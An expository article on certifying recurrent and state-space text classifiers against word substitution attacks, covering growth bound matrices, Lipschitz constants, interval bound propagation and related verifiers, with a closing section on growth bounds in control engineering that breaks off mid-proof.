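# Growth Bound Matrices and Lipschitz Regularisation in Recurrent Networks

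## Recurrent networks and how a small input change travels through them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each item to the next. At step t it combines the previous hidden state h_{t−1} with the current input v_t to produce the new state h_t. In text classification, each v_t is a word vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word. After the last word, a final layer turns the hidden state into one score per label, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

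Since every state feeds the next, a change to one word can affect everything after it. A network with a single unit and the rule h_t = a·h_{t−1} + v_t shows the possible outcomes. If one input changes by a small amount δ, the state k steps later changes by a^k·δ. After 200 steps, a = 0.9 leaves less than a billionth of the original change, a = 1 preserves all of it, and a = 1.1 multiplies it by about 190 million. Real networks have hundreds of units and nonlinear rules, so no single number a describes them, but changes in them shrink, persist or grow in the same way.

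Attackers can exploit a network that amplifies small changes. In a word substitution attack, the attacker replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, although a human reader would see the same meaning. One family of defences puts an upper limit on how far an input change of a given size can move the output, and trains the network to keep that limit small. The limit can be a single number, the Lipschitz constant, or a table of numbers, such as the growth bound matrix. Bouri and Saoud (2025) proposed this matrix for text classifiers in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*.

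### The LSTM and the state-space layer

The function that turns h_{t−1} and v_t into h_t is the state transition. Its plainest form is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function:

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U v_t + b)

Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b, and tanh maps each coordinate to a value between −1 and 1. Plain networks like this are hard to train on long sequences because the training gradients pass back through the same repeated multiplication as the shift δ above, and they also tend to vanish or explode.

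The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the classic repair. It carries a second vector, the cell state c_t, and regulates it with gates. Each gate has its own weights Θ for the word vector, U for the hidden state, and b for the offset:

f_t = σ(Θ_f v_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

i_t = σ(Θ_i v_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)

g_t = tanh(Θ_g v_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g)

o_t = σ(Θ_o v_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)

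c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here σ is the logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate update g_t is added, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state.

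A changed word therefore acts through four routes. One of them, the forget gate, multiplies the cell state, which may have built up over many earlier words. The hidden state stays between −1 and 1, but the cell state has no fixed bound. When the forget and input gates are both near 1, a coordinate of the cell state can gain almost 1 at every step. Bounding an LSTM's sensitivity therefore requires assuming some range for the cell state.

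A state-space layer drops the nonlinearity from the state transition altogether:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B v_t

y_t = C h_t + D v_t

The output y_t goes on to the next layer of the network. In the S4 layer, which Bouri and Saoud also treat, the matrices A and B come from a continuous-time system, dh/dt = A_c h + B_c v. With a step size τ and the identity matrix I, the discrete matrices are A = (I − τA_c/2)^{-1}(I + τA_c/2) and B = (I − τA_c/2)^{-1} τB_c. An eigenvalue λ of A_c becomes (1 + τλ/2)/(1 − τλ/2), whose absolute value is below 1 exactly when λ has a negative real part, so the discrete system decays if the continuous one does.

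In 2026, some large language models combine such layers with attention layers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's hybrids of Transformer and Mamba (a state-space layer whose coefficients depend on the input), which have 120 and 30 billion parameters. Recurrent layers are attractive because their memory has a fixed size, while the store that attention keeps grows with the text. However, a recurrent state does not keep past tokens as separate entries that the model could look up again, as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*.

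### From derivatives to a one-step bound

The Jacobian of a function F is the matrix whose entry (i, j) is ∂F_i/∂x_j, the rate at which output i changes when only input j changes. For the state-space layer, the Jacobian of the new state with respect to the old one is A for every text. For the plain tanh network, it is W with row i scaled by 1 − h_{t,i}², a factor between 0 and 1. This Jacobian varies from word to word, but its entry (i, j) never exceeds |W_ij| in absolute value. In an LSTM, every entry depends on the gates.

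A derivative describes infinitely small changes, and swapping a word is not one. The mean value theorem closes the gap. Suppose M is a matrix with M_ij ≥ |∂F_i/∂x_j| at every point of some domain. Take an input x and an altered input x + δ, fix one output i, and follow it along the straight line between the two: g(s) = F_i(x + sδ), with s running from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees some s* in between with g(1) − g(0) = g′(s*), and by the chain rule

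F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x) = Σ_j ∂F_i/∂x_j(x + s*δ) · δ_j

Taking absolute values and replacing each derivative by its limit gives

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

or |ΔF| ≤ M|δ| for short, with absolute values and the ≤ sign applying to each coordinate separately. This is a component-wise bound. Different outputs may need different points s*, which does no harm, because M_ij holds at all of them.

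The argument requires the domain to contain the whole segment from x to x + δ. For example, a function can equal 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, equal 1 on the interval from 2 to 3, and be undefined in between. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, yet the function jumps by 1. Word vectors have the same kind of gaps, since the line from "good" to "decent" runs through points that belong to no word. Bounding the derivatives only at the words themselves is therefore not enough. The usual remedy is to bound them over a box that contains all the vectors in question, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A box is convex, so it contains the segment between any two of its points.

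### One number instead of a matrix

The Lipschitz constant of F is a single number, the smallest L for which ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. The double bars denote a norm, a measure of a vector's size, and the constant depends on the norm. Three common norms are the largest absolute coordinate (the maximum norm), the sum of the absolute coordinates, and the Euclidean length. The two sides of the inequality can use different norms. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define a constant for each pairing of input and output norms. They note that this is unusual in mathematics but useful in work on provable robustness.

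The component-wise bound shows what each choice costs. If the only thing known about δ is its largest coordinate, then Σ_j M_ij|δ_j| is at most the sum of row i times that coordinate. The largest row sum of M is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm. If the thing known is the sum of the |δ_j|, then the same expression is at most the largest entry of row i times that sum, and the largest single entry of M will do. Here are four such constants for one small matrix, M = [[0.5, 0.2], [0.1, 0.4]], written row by row:

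| Input change measured by | Output change measured by | Constant obtained from M | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest coordinate | largest coordinate | largest row sum | 0.70 |
| sum of coordinates | largest coordinate | largest entry | 0.50 |
| sum of coordinates | sum of coordinates | largest column sum | 0.60 |
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | largest singular value | 0.61 |

The first two rows are easy to mix up. In an appendix, Bouri and Saoud take the largest entry of their matrix as a Lipschitz constant while measuring changes in the maximum norm. The function F(x) = x_1 + x_2 is a counterexample. Both derivatives equal 1, so the largest entry is 1, but raising each coordinate by 0.1 raises F by 0.2. With 300-dimensional word vectors, the true constant can be 300 times the largest entry. The error comes from replacing the size of the gradient with its largest component, when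 the maximum norm requires the sum of all its components. It does not affect their component-wise bound, which they prove by the mean value argument above.

### How the change builds up over a sequence

Run the same network twice, once on the original text and once on a text whose word vectors differ by δ_1, δ_2 and so on. Write Δh_t for the difference between the two hidden states after step t. The state transition has two inputs, the old state and the new word, so its matrix of derivative limits splits into a block M_h for the state and a block M_v for the word. The one-step bound becomes a recursion:

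|Δh_t| ≤ M_h |Δh_{t−1}| + M_v |δ_t|

For word substitutions, each coordinate of |δ_t| is the largest difference in that coordinate between the original word's vector and those of its permitted synonyms. If the word has none, |δ_t| is zero. In an LSTM, Δh must be the change in the hidden state and the cell state stacked into one vector. The cell state also carries the change forward, so a bound on the change in h_t alone is not enough to bound the change at the next step.

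All the entries are nonnegative, so a larger |Δh_{t−1}| can only enlarge the right-hand side, and the inequality can go into itself again and again. If both runs start from the same state, the result is

|Δh_t| ≤ M_v|δ_t| + M_h M_v|δ_{t−1}| + M_h² M_v|δ_{t−2}| + … + M_h^{t−1} M_v|δ_1|

Each term corresponds to one word. Entry (i, j) of M_h^k M_v bounds how strongly coordinate j of the word k steps back can affect unit i.

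Now let every word change by up to the same amount |δ|. Each additional word adds a nonnegative term, so the bound climbs with the length of the text, and the question is whether it levels off. It does so for every |δ| and every M_v if and only if the powers of M_h shrink to zero, which in turn happens exactly when the spectral radius of M_h, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Ćwiszewski and Kryszewski (2026), in *A Spectral Approach to Fixed Points in Product Spaces*, a work of pure mathematics that starts from the same kind of matrix estimate, list these conditions as equivalent, together with the formula for the infinite sum: I + M_h + M_h² + … = (I − M_h)^{-1}. The long-run limit is therefore

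|Δh| ≤ (I − M_h)^{-1} M_v |δ|

The sum approaches this value from below, so the limit holds for a text of any length. If the spectral radius is 1 or more, the recursion still gives a finite bound for a text of fixed length, but that bound may grow with every word. It may grow only because M_h overstates the derivatives, so a growing bound does not prove that the network is unstable.

#### A network with two units

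This example uses M_h = [[0.5, 0.2], [0.1, 0.4]], the matrix from the table above, and sets M_v to the identity, so that each word coordinate feeds one unit. A plain tanh network with W = M_h and U = I has exactly these bounds. Each coordinate of each word may change by at most 0.1. The eigenvalues of M_h are 0.6 and 0.3, both below 1, so a long-run limit exists. The last column of the next table shows the coarser method, which uses only the row-sum constant 0.7 and multiplies by it at each step.

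| After step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Either unit, maximum-norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.215 | 0.177 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.243 | 0.192 | 0.253 |
| 5 | 0.260 | 0.201 | 0.277 |
| long run | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.333 |

The component-wise limits are 0.286 and 0.214. The single-number method gives 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 0.333 for both units, which is 17 per cent too high for the first and 56 per cent too high for the second, because at every step it applies the sensitivity of the more sensitive unit to both.

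The gap can be much larger than this. Ćwiszewski and Kryszewski use triangular matrices to show that a matrix with a small spectral radius can have arbitrarily large row sums. For M_h = [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]], the spectral radius is 0.5 and the largest row sum is 5.5. A maximum-norm recursion multiplies by 5.5 at each step and soon becomes too large to be useful, while the component-wise limits for the same input changes of 0.1 settle at 2.2 and 0.2. The 2.2 reflects real growth, since unit 2 feeds unit 1 with a weight of 5 and a shift can therefore grow before it fades.

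Changing the norm can partly fix the single-number method. Ćwiszewski and Kryszewski prove that whenever the spectral radius is below 1, some weighting of the coordinates gives a maximum norm in which the matrix's constant is also below 1. A state transition whose constant for the state is below 1 in a fixed norm is a contraction, and some recurrent networks are built to have this property. In the two-unit example, halving the first coordinate before taking the maximum lowers the constant from 0.7 to 0.6. In the original units, the long-run limit then improves from 0.333 to 0.25 for the second unit but worsens to 0.5 for the first.

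Even the component-wise bound can be loose, because it ignores signs. If the weight 0.2 in the example were −0.2, M_h would stay the same, but in a linear layer the largest shift that any sequence of changes could cause in unit 1 would be about 0.25, because some of the contributions cancel. M_h also combines the worst value of each derivative, and these values may not all occur at the same input. In a tanh network, the slopes fall below 1 as soon as the units leave zero, so the true shifts are smaller still. In a linear layer whose weights are all nonnegative, nothing cancels when every input coordinate rises by its full allowance, so the shift equals the bound after any number of steps.

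The recursion holds for any change in the input, including changes the network should respond to. In the two-unit network, the limit on a single word's influence falls to about a tenth of its initial value after five more words and to less than one per cent after ten. This protects the final state against a synonym early in the review, but it also prevents the network from remembering whether that early word was "good" or "terrible", unless later words repeat the information.

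### When a bound proves that the label cannot change

A limit on how far the scores can move settles nothing until one compares it with the distance between them. A classifier picks the label with the highest score. Let F_y be that score, and suppose that each score F_j can move by at most r_j. The label is safe if

F_y − r_y > F_j + r_j for every other label j

since even the worst combination then leaves F_y on top. This is the margin condition, the margin being the lead of the winning score over the runner-up. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, give the version for a single number L. In the maximum norm the label cannot change as long as the input moves by less than the margin divided by 2L. In the Euclidean norm the divisor is √2·L, and when the sum of absolute coordinates measures both input and output it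 is L.

If the two units in the example are the scores for "positive" and "negative", the component-wise limits allow the margin between them to shrink by at most 0.286 + 0.214 = 0.5, and the maximum-norm limit allows it to shrink by at most 0.667. A review with a margin of 0.6 is therefore provably safe under the component-wise limits, but the maximum-norm limit is too loose to prove it.

The margin condition also explains why a small Lipschitz constant is of little use by itself. Dividing all the scores by ten reduces the constant and every margin tenfold, so the same reviews remain safe. Training therefore has to lower the sensitivity while keeping the scores apart.

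A proof of this kind, called a certificate, covers every permitted change, including those nobody has tried. Surviving an attack is a much weaker result. Bouri and Saoud let each word stay or be replaced by one of up to eight neighbours, so a sentence with twenty replaceable words has up to 9^20 variants, about 12 billion billion, and an attack program examines a tiny fraction of them. Brau and colleagues recall that many defences looked strong against the attacks of their day but later failed against better or merely better-tuned ones. They also insist that robustness and certifiability are independent, since a network may resist every change without anyone being able to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify even when its margins are tiny.

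Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof of stability exists. It is a lower bound on the share that is truly safe, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, provided that both refer to the same set of permitted changes. Computing the exact share is infeasible for most networks, since complete verification is NP-complete even for feed-forward networks with ReLU activations (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero). Certified accuracy counts only correct answers because a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, and even a review that the network misclassifies can have a strong certificate.

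### Penalties and constraints

One of two ways to impose the limit during training is to add a penalty term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The designer weights this term to set the trade-off between classification errors and sensitivity. Brau and colleagues give the example of Parseval networks, which add (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The term is zero only when W is orthogonal, and an orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean length, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In practice the two goals compete, so W ends up near an orthogonal matrix but is not guaranteed to reach one.

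A constraint restricts training to networks that satisfy the limit. Training adjusts free parameters θ, and a fixed formula turns any θ into an admissible matrix W. The formula can divide θ by its largest singular value, or it can take the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which always gives an orthogonal matrix. The limit then holds throughout training, whatever values θ takes. However, the formula must be evaluated on each forward pass, and the constraint excludes networks that might have fitted the data better.

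Networks trained with a penalty can also have certificates, because the mean value argument holds however the weights were obtained. After training, one can compute M, run the recursion and check the margin condition for each text. Any certificate obtained this way is as certain as one for a constrained network. However, a penalty does not fix the size of M in advance. The spectral radius of M_h may be 0.6 or 1.1, and until someone calculates it, a low value of the penalty proves nothing about any particular review.

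## Interval bound training against word substitutions

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every unit in a network a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value, so a text classifier can process a whole set of altered reviews in one pass. Researchers first used IBP to certify image classifiers. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) extended it to the LSTM and trained networks whose predictions, on most test reviews, provably stay the same under every combination of permitted substitutions.

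### The permitted substitutions

Each word x_i of a text x has a set S(x, i) containing the word itself and its permitted replacements. The attacker picks one member from every set. For IMDB film reviews, this allows a median of 10^31 texts per review and a maximum of 10^271. *S-GBT* (2026), which extends the growth bound matrix to second derivatives, still defines the attacker's options through synonym sets.

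Jia and colleagues take each word's replacements from its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that had been adjusted to push antonyms apart. At test time, they also use a language model to rule out replacements that make the passage much less likely. The allowed replacements are always based on the original text, so the attacker cannot replace a replacement. Chains of near-synonyms soon lose the original meaning. When the researchers merged all words connected by such chains, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Giving all connected words the same vector would therefore destroy the information that the classifier needs.

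### How attack programs search

The usual attacks need only the classifier's output probabilities. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) finds the synonym for each word that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It multiplies this drop by a weight that reflects the word's saliency, which is how far the probability falls when an "unknown word" marker replaces the word. It then makes the replacements in descending order of this score until the label changes. TextFooler ranks words by how much the prediction shifts when each one is deleted. It then works down the ranking, accepting only replacements that have the same part of speech and keep the sentence's meaning close to the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder.

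Both programs are greedy, so they can miss replacements that work only in combination. The genetic attack instead keeps a population of altered texts, selects those that most reduce the correct label's probability, combines words from two of them and adds further random substitutions. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) also keeps many texts. It changes each one by copying some words from the best version of that text so far and some from the best text in the whole swarm, with occasional random changes.

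Jia and colleagues ran the genetic attack with 60 candidates over 40 rounds. On 1,000 reviews, the attack took more than three hours against one of their convolutional networks (CNNs), which process short windows of words. Computing certificates for the same reviews took five seconds.

### From a synonym set to an LSTM state

The interval computation starts from the smallest box that contains the vectors of all words in S(x, i). Three synonyms with the vectors (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6) give the box [0.2, 0.6] × [0.5, 0.7]. A certificate also has to cover points in the box that don't correspond to any word, such as (0.6, 0.7).

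To reduce this waste, Jia and colleagues pass the fixed, pre-trained vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the box, so that training can move synonyms into positions that fit in a small box. Their CNN reached 72.5% certified accuracy on development data with this layer, but never exceeded 52.2% without it.

The box then passes through the LSTM one operation at a time. Write each interval as a midpoint m and a half-width r. The weighted sum inside a gate, Θv + Uh + b, has

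midpoint Θm_v + Um_h + b and half-width |Θ|r_v + |U|r_h

where |Θ| and |U| contain the absolute values of the weights. The functions σ and tanh always increase, so applying them to the two ends of an interval gives the two ends of the result. For the product of two intervals, one multiplies the ends in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and the largest result. These rules give intervals for f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} and i_t ⊙ g_t. Adding the lower limits and the upper limits gives the new cell state, and one more product, o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), gives the hidden state.

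In a plain tanh network, the half-width formula is the recursion |W||Δh_{t−1}| + |U||δ_t| from the previous section. IBP is at least as tight as this recursion because it applies tanh to the interval endpoints computed for the given text, which narrows the interval wherever the slope of tanh is below 1.

### Why the intervals widen

Suppose the forget gate lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the old cell value in [0.9, 1.1]. The four products of their endpoints are 0.36, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.66, so the result lies in [0.36, 0.66]. This interval has width 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the old cell value, even though the gate is always below 1.

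For positive intervals, the new width equals the gate's midpoint times the cell's width plus the cell's midpoint times the gate's width. Here that is 0.5 × 0.20 + 1.0 × 0.20 = 0.30. The gate halves the cell's width to 0.10, but the gate's own width adds 0.20. This added width grows with the cell state, so the same gate applied to a cell value in [4.9, 5.1] gives [1.96, 3.06], a width of 1.10.

Some of this width is real, since a changed word can move the gate. The rest comes from treating the gate and the cell value as independent when both depend on the same earlier words. Suppose every substitution that raises the gate lowers the cell value by the same amount: f = 0.5 + 0.1s and c = 1 − 0.1s, with s between −1 and 1. The combination 0.6 × 1.1 cannot then occur, and the product actually lies in [0.44, 0.54], a third of the computed width. The next step still starts from [0.36, 0.66] and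 may multiply the excess by another uncertain gate. Over a review of several hundred words, these excesses can accumulate until the limits on the final score are too wide to prove that the prediction stays the same.

### Training on the worst case

An ordinary LSTM has no reason to keep its intervals narrow, so Jia and colleagues put the intervals into the loss:

(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (upper limit of the loss over the box)

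Suppose a positive review has an original score of 1.3 and a computed interval of [0.5, 2.1], where scores above 0 mean "positive". The loss is log(1 + e^{−score}), which is 0.24 at the original score and 0.47 at the lower end. With κ = 0.8, the value used for IMDB, the combined loss is 0.43. Training can reduce it by raising the score or by narrowing the interval. The review already has a certificate, because even the lower end is positive.

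The researchers shrink each box towards the original word vector at first, then let it grow to full size over a number of passes through the data (20 for the LSTM). Starting with full-size boxes instead reduced the LSTM's certified accuracy on development data from 62.5% to 43.7%. Each pass took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

The main results are for 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The LSTM reads each review in both directions and averages its hidden states. Data augmentation means training on each example and four randomly altered copies of it.

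| Network and training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, data augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, interval training | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| CNN, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN, data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN, interval training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of robust reviews lies between the two columns. For the interval-trained LSTM, the columns differ by only 1.7 points, so very few robust reviews go uncertified because of loose intervals. For the augmented LSTM, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 33%.

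However, loose bounds can still limit what a model learns even if the intervals are tight by the end of training, because training penalises any behaviour that the intervals cannot bound well, including harmless behaviour. This may partly explain why the LSTM ended 11 points behind the CNN, though Jia and colleagues suspect the LSTM's long chain of computations. The CNN's clean accuracy also fell, from 89% to 81%. It reached only 86% on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help.

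On SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, a simple network that sums word vectors reached 72.7% certified accuracy, while its clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. SNLI's sentences are much shorter than IMDB's reviews, and data augmentation reached 68.5% accuracy under attack, far higher than on IMDB, but its certified accuracy was only 7.7%.

An LSTM can still learn to remember early words when trained with interval bounds. In a synthetic task, the label depended on whether the first and last words of a sequence matched, and the attacker could replace every word in between with any word. An LSTM trained this way reached 100% certified accuracy. But the sequences had at most ten words, so the result is only weak evidence about reviews with hundreds of words.

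### Tighter bounds and their cost

Later verifiers replaced the fixed limits with limits that depend on the inputs. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, enclose each product in an LSTM between two planes. In the example above, with the gate's value in place of the weighted sum that POPQORN uses, two valid planes are

0.4c + 0.9f − 0.36 ≤ f·c ≤ 0.6c + 0.9f − 0.54

Substituting f = 0.5 + 0.1s and c = 1 − 0.1s gives a lower limit of 0.49 + 0.05s and an upper limit of 0.51 + 0.03s. Over all s, the lowest value is 0.44 and the highest is 0.54, which matches the true interval exactly. The planes preserve the opposite movement of f and c, and POPQORN carries this relationship from the output back to the input.

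POPQORN is slow because it finds its planes by gradient descent. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 examples took about four hours for LSTMs with four input steps and a day for those with 14.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes, which express every quantity as a midpoint plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, like s in the example. Weighted sums are then exact. Each nonlinear operation adds one new unknown for its approximation error, and explicit formulas replace POPQORN's gradient descent. The certified radius is the largest change to a single word vector, measured by its largest coordinate, that provably leaves the label intact. For a plain recurrent network on film reviews, the average radius rose from 0.0091 with POPQORN to 0.0207 with Cert-RNN, and the running time fell from 22 hours to 40 minutes. For an LSTM on the same reviews, POPQORN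 took more than 24 hours for a single word, while Cert-RNN finished its run in 41 hours with an average radius of 0.0080.

Tighter bounds helped less when they were used in training. On a dataset of malicious web addresses, the average radius of a plain recurrent network rose from 0.0361 to 0.0702 with interval training, and to 0.0730 when Du and colleagues trained with their own tighter bounds. Most of the improvement came from including any worst case in the loss.

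These radii do not certify robustness to synonym substitution. A radius of 0.008 covers a replacement only if its vector differs from the original word's by at most 0.008 in each of 100 coordinates, and near-synonyms in pre-trained vectors are usually much further apart. The text experiments also varied only one word at a time, whereas Jia and colleagues' attacker can change every word at once.

In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) present ARC, a method that lets the user specify string transformations, such as substituting a synonym or duplicating a word. ARC uses the LSTM's recursion to avoid listing every altered text. With a budget of two substitutions, for example, the state after word t with one substitution used can arise in two ways: the substitution came earlier and the network now reads the original word, or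 none came earlier and it now reads a synonym. ARC encloses the states from both cases in one set. The number of sets grows with the budget, and Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, describe ARC as suited to a small number of changes. Zhang and colleagues also train with these sets, and report greater robustness to combinations of transformations than existing techniques gave.

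Research on large language models has mostly used randomised smoothing instead, which certifies a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the text. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied it to synonym substitution and the Transformer model BERT, using only the model's outputs. *CluCERT* (2025) extends the approach to large language models and draws 1,000 altered copies per input. The guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model. Interval methods are still used for recurrences, as in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026).

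### A Lipschitz certificate for edited text

Intervals require a text of fixed length, so they do not directly cover inserted or deleted characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues handle these with a Lipschitz constant. They measure the input change by the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character replacements, insertions and deletions that turn one text into another. If the margin between two labels can change by at most G per edit, then

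certified number of edits = margin / G, rounded down

A margin of 2.7 with G = 1 therefore certifies two edits. G is the product of one factor for the final layer, one for each convolutional layer and one for the character vectors. The factor for the character vectors is the larger of the length of the longest vector, which limits the effect of an insertion or deletion, and the greatest distance between two vectors, which limits the effect of a replacement.

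The classifier is convolutional, which makes this calculation much easier. An inserted character changes only the few windows that contain it, and the network sums over all positions, so shifting the remaining text does not change the sum. A recurrent network would carry the change through every later step.

On AG-News, a dataset of news topics, the best network had 74.8% clean accuracy, and the Lipschitz certificate guaranteed 38.8% accuracy under one edit. Trying every possible edit showed that the true figure was 62.1%. An interval method certified 29.1% and took about 32 seconds per text, compared with a hundredth of a second for the Lipschitz certificate. On IMDB, however, the interval method certified 61.5% for one network, while the Lipschitz bound certified only 31.4%.

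Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared a penalty on G with a constraint that fixes it at 1 by dividing each layer by its own constant. These are their results for one choice of norm on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences:

| Training | G | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 2,850 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| penalty weight 0.001 | 65 | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| penalty weight 0.01 | 1.4 | 60.1% | 1.7% |
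| penalty weight 0.1 | below 0.05 | 56.2% | 55.7% |
| constraint | 1 | 62.8% | 7.3% |

A classifier that always gives the same answer scores exactly 55.7%, so that figure in the fourth row is not evidence of success. The weaker penalties cut G by a factor of up to 2,000 but certified almost nothing, because nearly all margins stayed below G.

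## Growth bounds in control engineering

Control engineers use component-wise bounds to predict where a physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, can end up. A differential equation describes its motion:

dx/dt = f(x, u) + disturbance

The state x might hold a car's position and heading, and the control input u its speed and steering angle. Sensors have errors, so the engineer knows only that the state lies in some small box. The reachable set contains every state the system can be in after a time τ, starting from anywhere in that box. For most systems nobody can compute this set exactly, but a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it is enough to prove that the car will not hit a wall.

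*TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019) describes a software library for this task that encloses the reachable set in another box. Zonotopes, ellipsoids and polytopes usually fit more tightly, but a box can be stored as two vectors, and two overlapping boxes always intersect in a box. *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity* (2019) lists several ways to compute an enclosing box, including growth bounds, differential inequalities, Taylor models and monotonicity.

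### One trajectory and a margin around it

The definition of a growth bound used here comes from Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*. Fix a time τ and a set K of starting states. Let φ(τ, p, u) be the state that the undisturbed system reaches at time τ if it starts at p and the input stays at u. A growth bound is a function β(r, u) that turns a vector r of initial distances into a vector of final distances. Increasing r must never lower β. For every p in K and every trajectory ξ that starts in K, with or without disturbances, it must also satisfy

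|ξ(τ) − φ(τ, p, u)| ≤ β(|ξ(0) − p|, u)

in each coordinate separately. Both trajectories must exist up to time τ, since the solutions of some nonlinear equations run off to infinity sooner.

To enclose the reachable set of a box with centre c and half-widths r, it is enough to compute the trajectory from c, because all other trajectories from the box end within β(r, u) of it. The bound needs to hold only for starting points in K and can differ between inputs, which makes the boxes tighter. The trajectories being compared receive the same input, so β does not have to cover the effect of changing it.

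### The formula

Reissig and colleagues derive a growth bound from the derivatives of f. Suppose the disturbance in each coordinate i stays between −w_i and w_i. Choose a matrix L, which may depend on u, with

L_ii ≥ ∂f_i/∂x_i

L_ij ≥ |∂f_i/∂x_j| for j ≠ i

The diagonal entries limit the signed derivatives and may be negative, while the others limit absolute values. Then

β(r, u) = e^{Lτ} r + ∫₀^τ e^{Ls} w ds

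is a growth bound. The matrix exponential e^{Lτ} is the sum I + Lτ + (Lτ)²/2 + …, and it carries the initial differences forward to time τ. The integral adds up the disturbances, each of which has had some time s to grow or fade.

The limits in L must hold throughout a convex region that contains every trajectory from K up to time τ. These trajectories are not known in advance, so in practice a standard algorithm first computes a rough enclosure of them, and interval arithmetic then bounds the derivatives over that enclosure.

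As an example, take L = [[−1, 0.5], [0.5, −1]], τ = 1 and no disturbance. The starting points differ by up to 0.1 in the first coordinate and agree in the second, so r = (0.1, 0). The exponential is

e^L ≈ [[0.415, 0.192], [0.192, 0.415]]

and the bound is about (0.041, 0.019). The first difference has shrunk by more than half, and some of it has leaked into the second coordinate.

Meyer and colleagues' library also offers a version that replaces L with a single number, an upper bound on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian of f. For the maximum norm, the logarithmic norm is the largest row sum after every off-diagonal entry is replaced by its absolute value. Here the bound is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The table compares the two versions and also shows the result of using absolute values on the diagonal of L.

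| Bound | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| matrix L | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| single number −0.5 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| absolute values on the diagonal | 0.307 | 0.142 |

Using a single number gives a box with more than four times the area, because it assigns the second coordinate the same initial uncertainty as the first. Dropping the minus signs loosens the bound far more, because the bound on the difference then grows instead of shrinking.

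A disturbance of up to 0.01 in each coordinate adds about 0.008 to each component of the bound, which becomes (0.049, 0.027). Over longer times the initial difference fades, and the disturbance term levels off at 0.02.

The integral term covers disturbances that vary over time as well as constant ones. Kapela and Zgliczynski (2007), in *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions*, warn against checking only constant disturbances. Their example is a frictionless oscillator, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. Its motion stays bounded under any constant push, but a small push that alternates in step with its swings makes them grow without limit.

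### Why the diagonal keeps its sign

The proof compares the difference between two trajectories with a vector ρ(t) that starts at r and follows

dρ/dt = Lρ + w

The solution of this equation at time τ is exactly β(r, u), so it remains to show that the difference never overtakes ρ. Reissig and colleagues first make ρ grow slightly faster, by adding a small positive constant to its rate. Suppose that some coordinate i of the difference is then the first to reach its limit, with the first trajectory above the second, so that x_i − y_i = ρ_i. By the mean value theorem, the undisturbed part of the difference changes at the rate

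f_i(x) − f_i(y) = Σ_j ∂f_i/∂x_j · (x_j − y_j)

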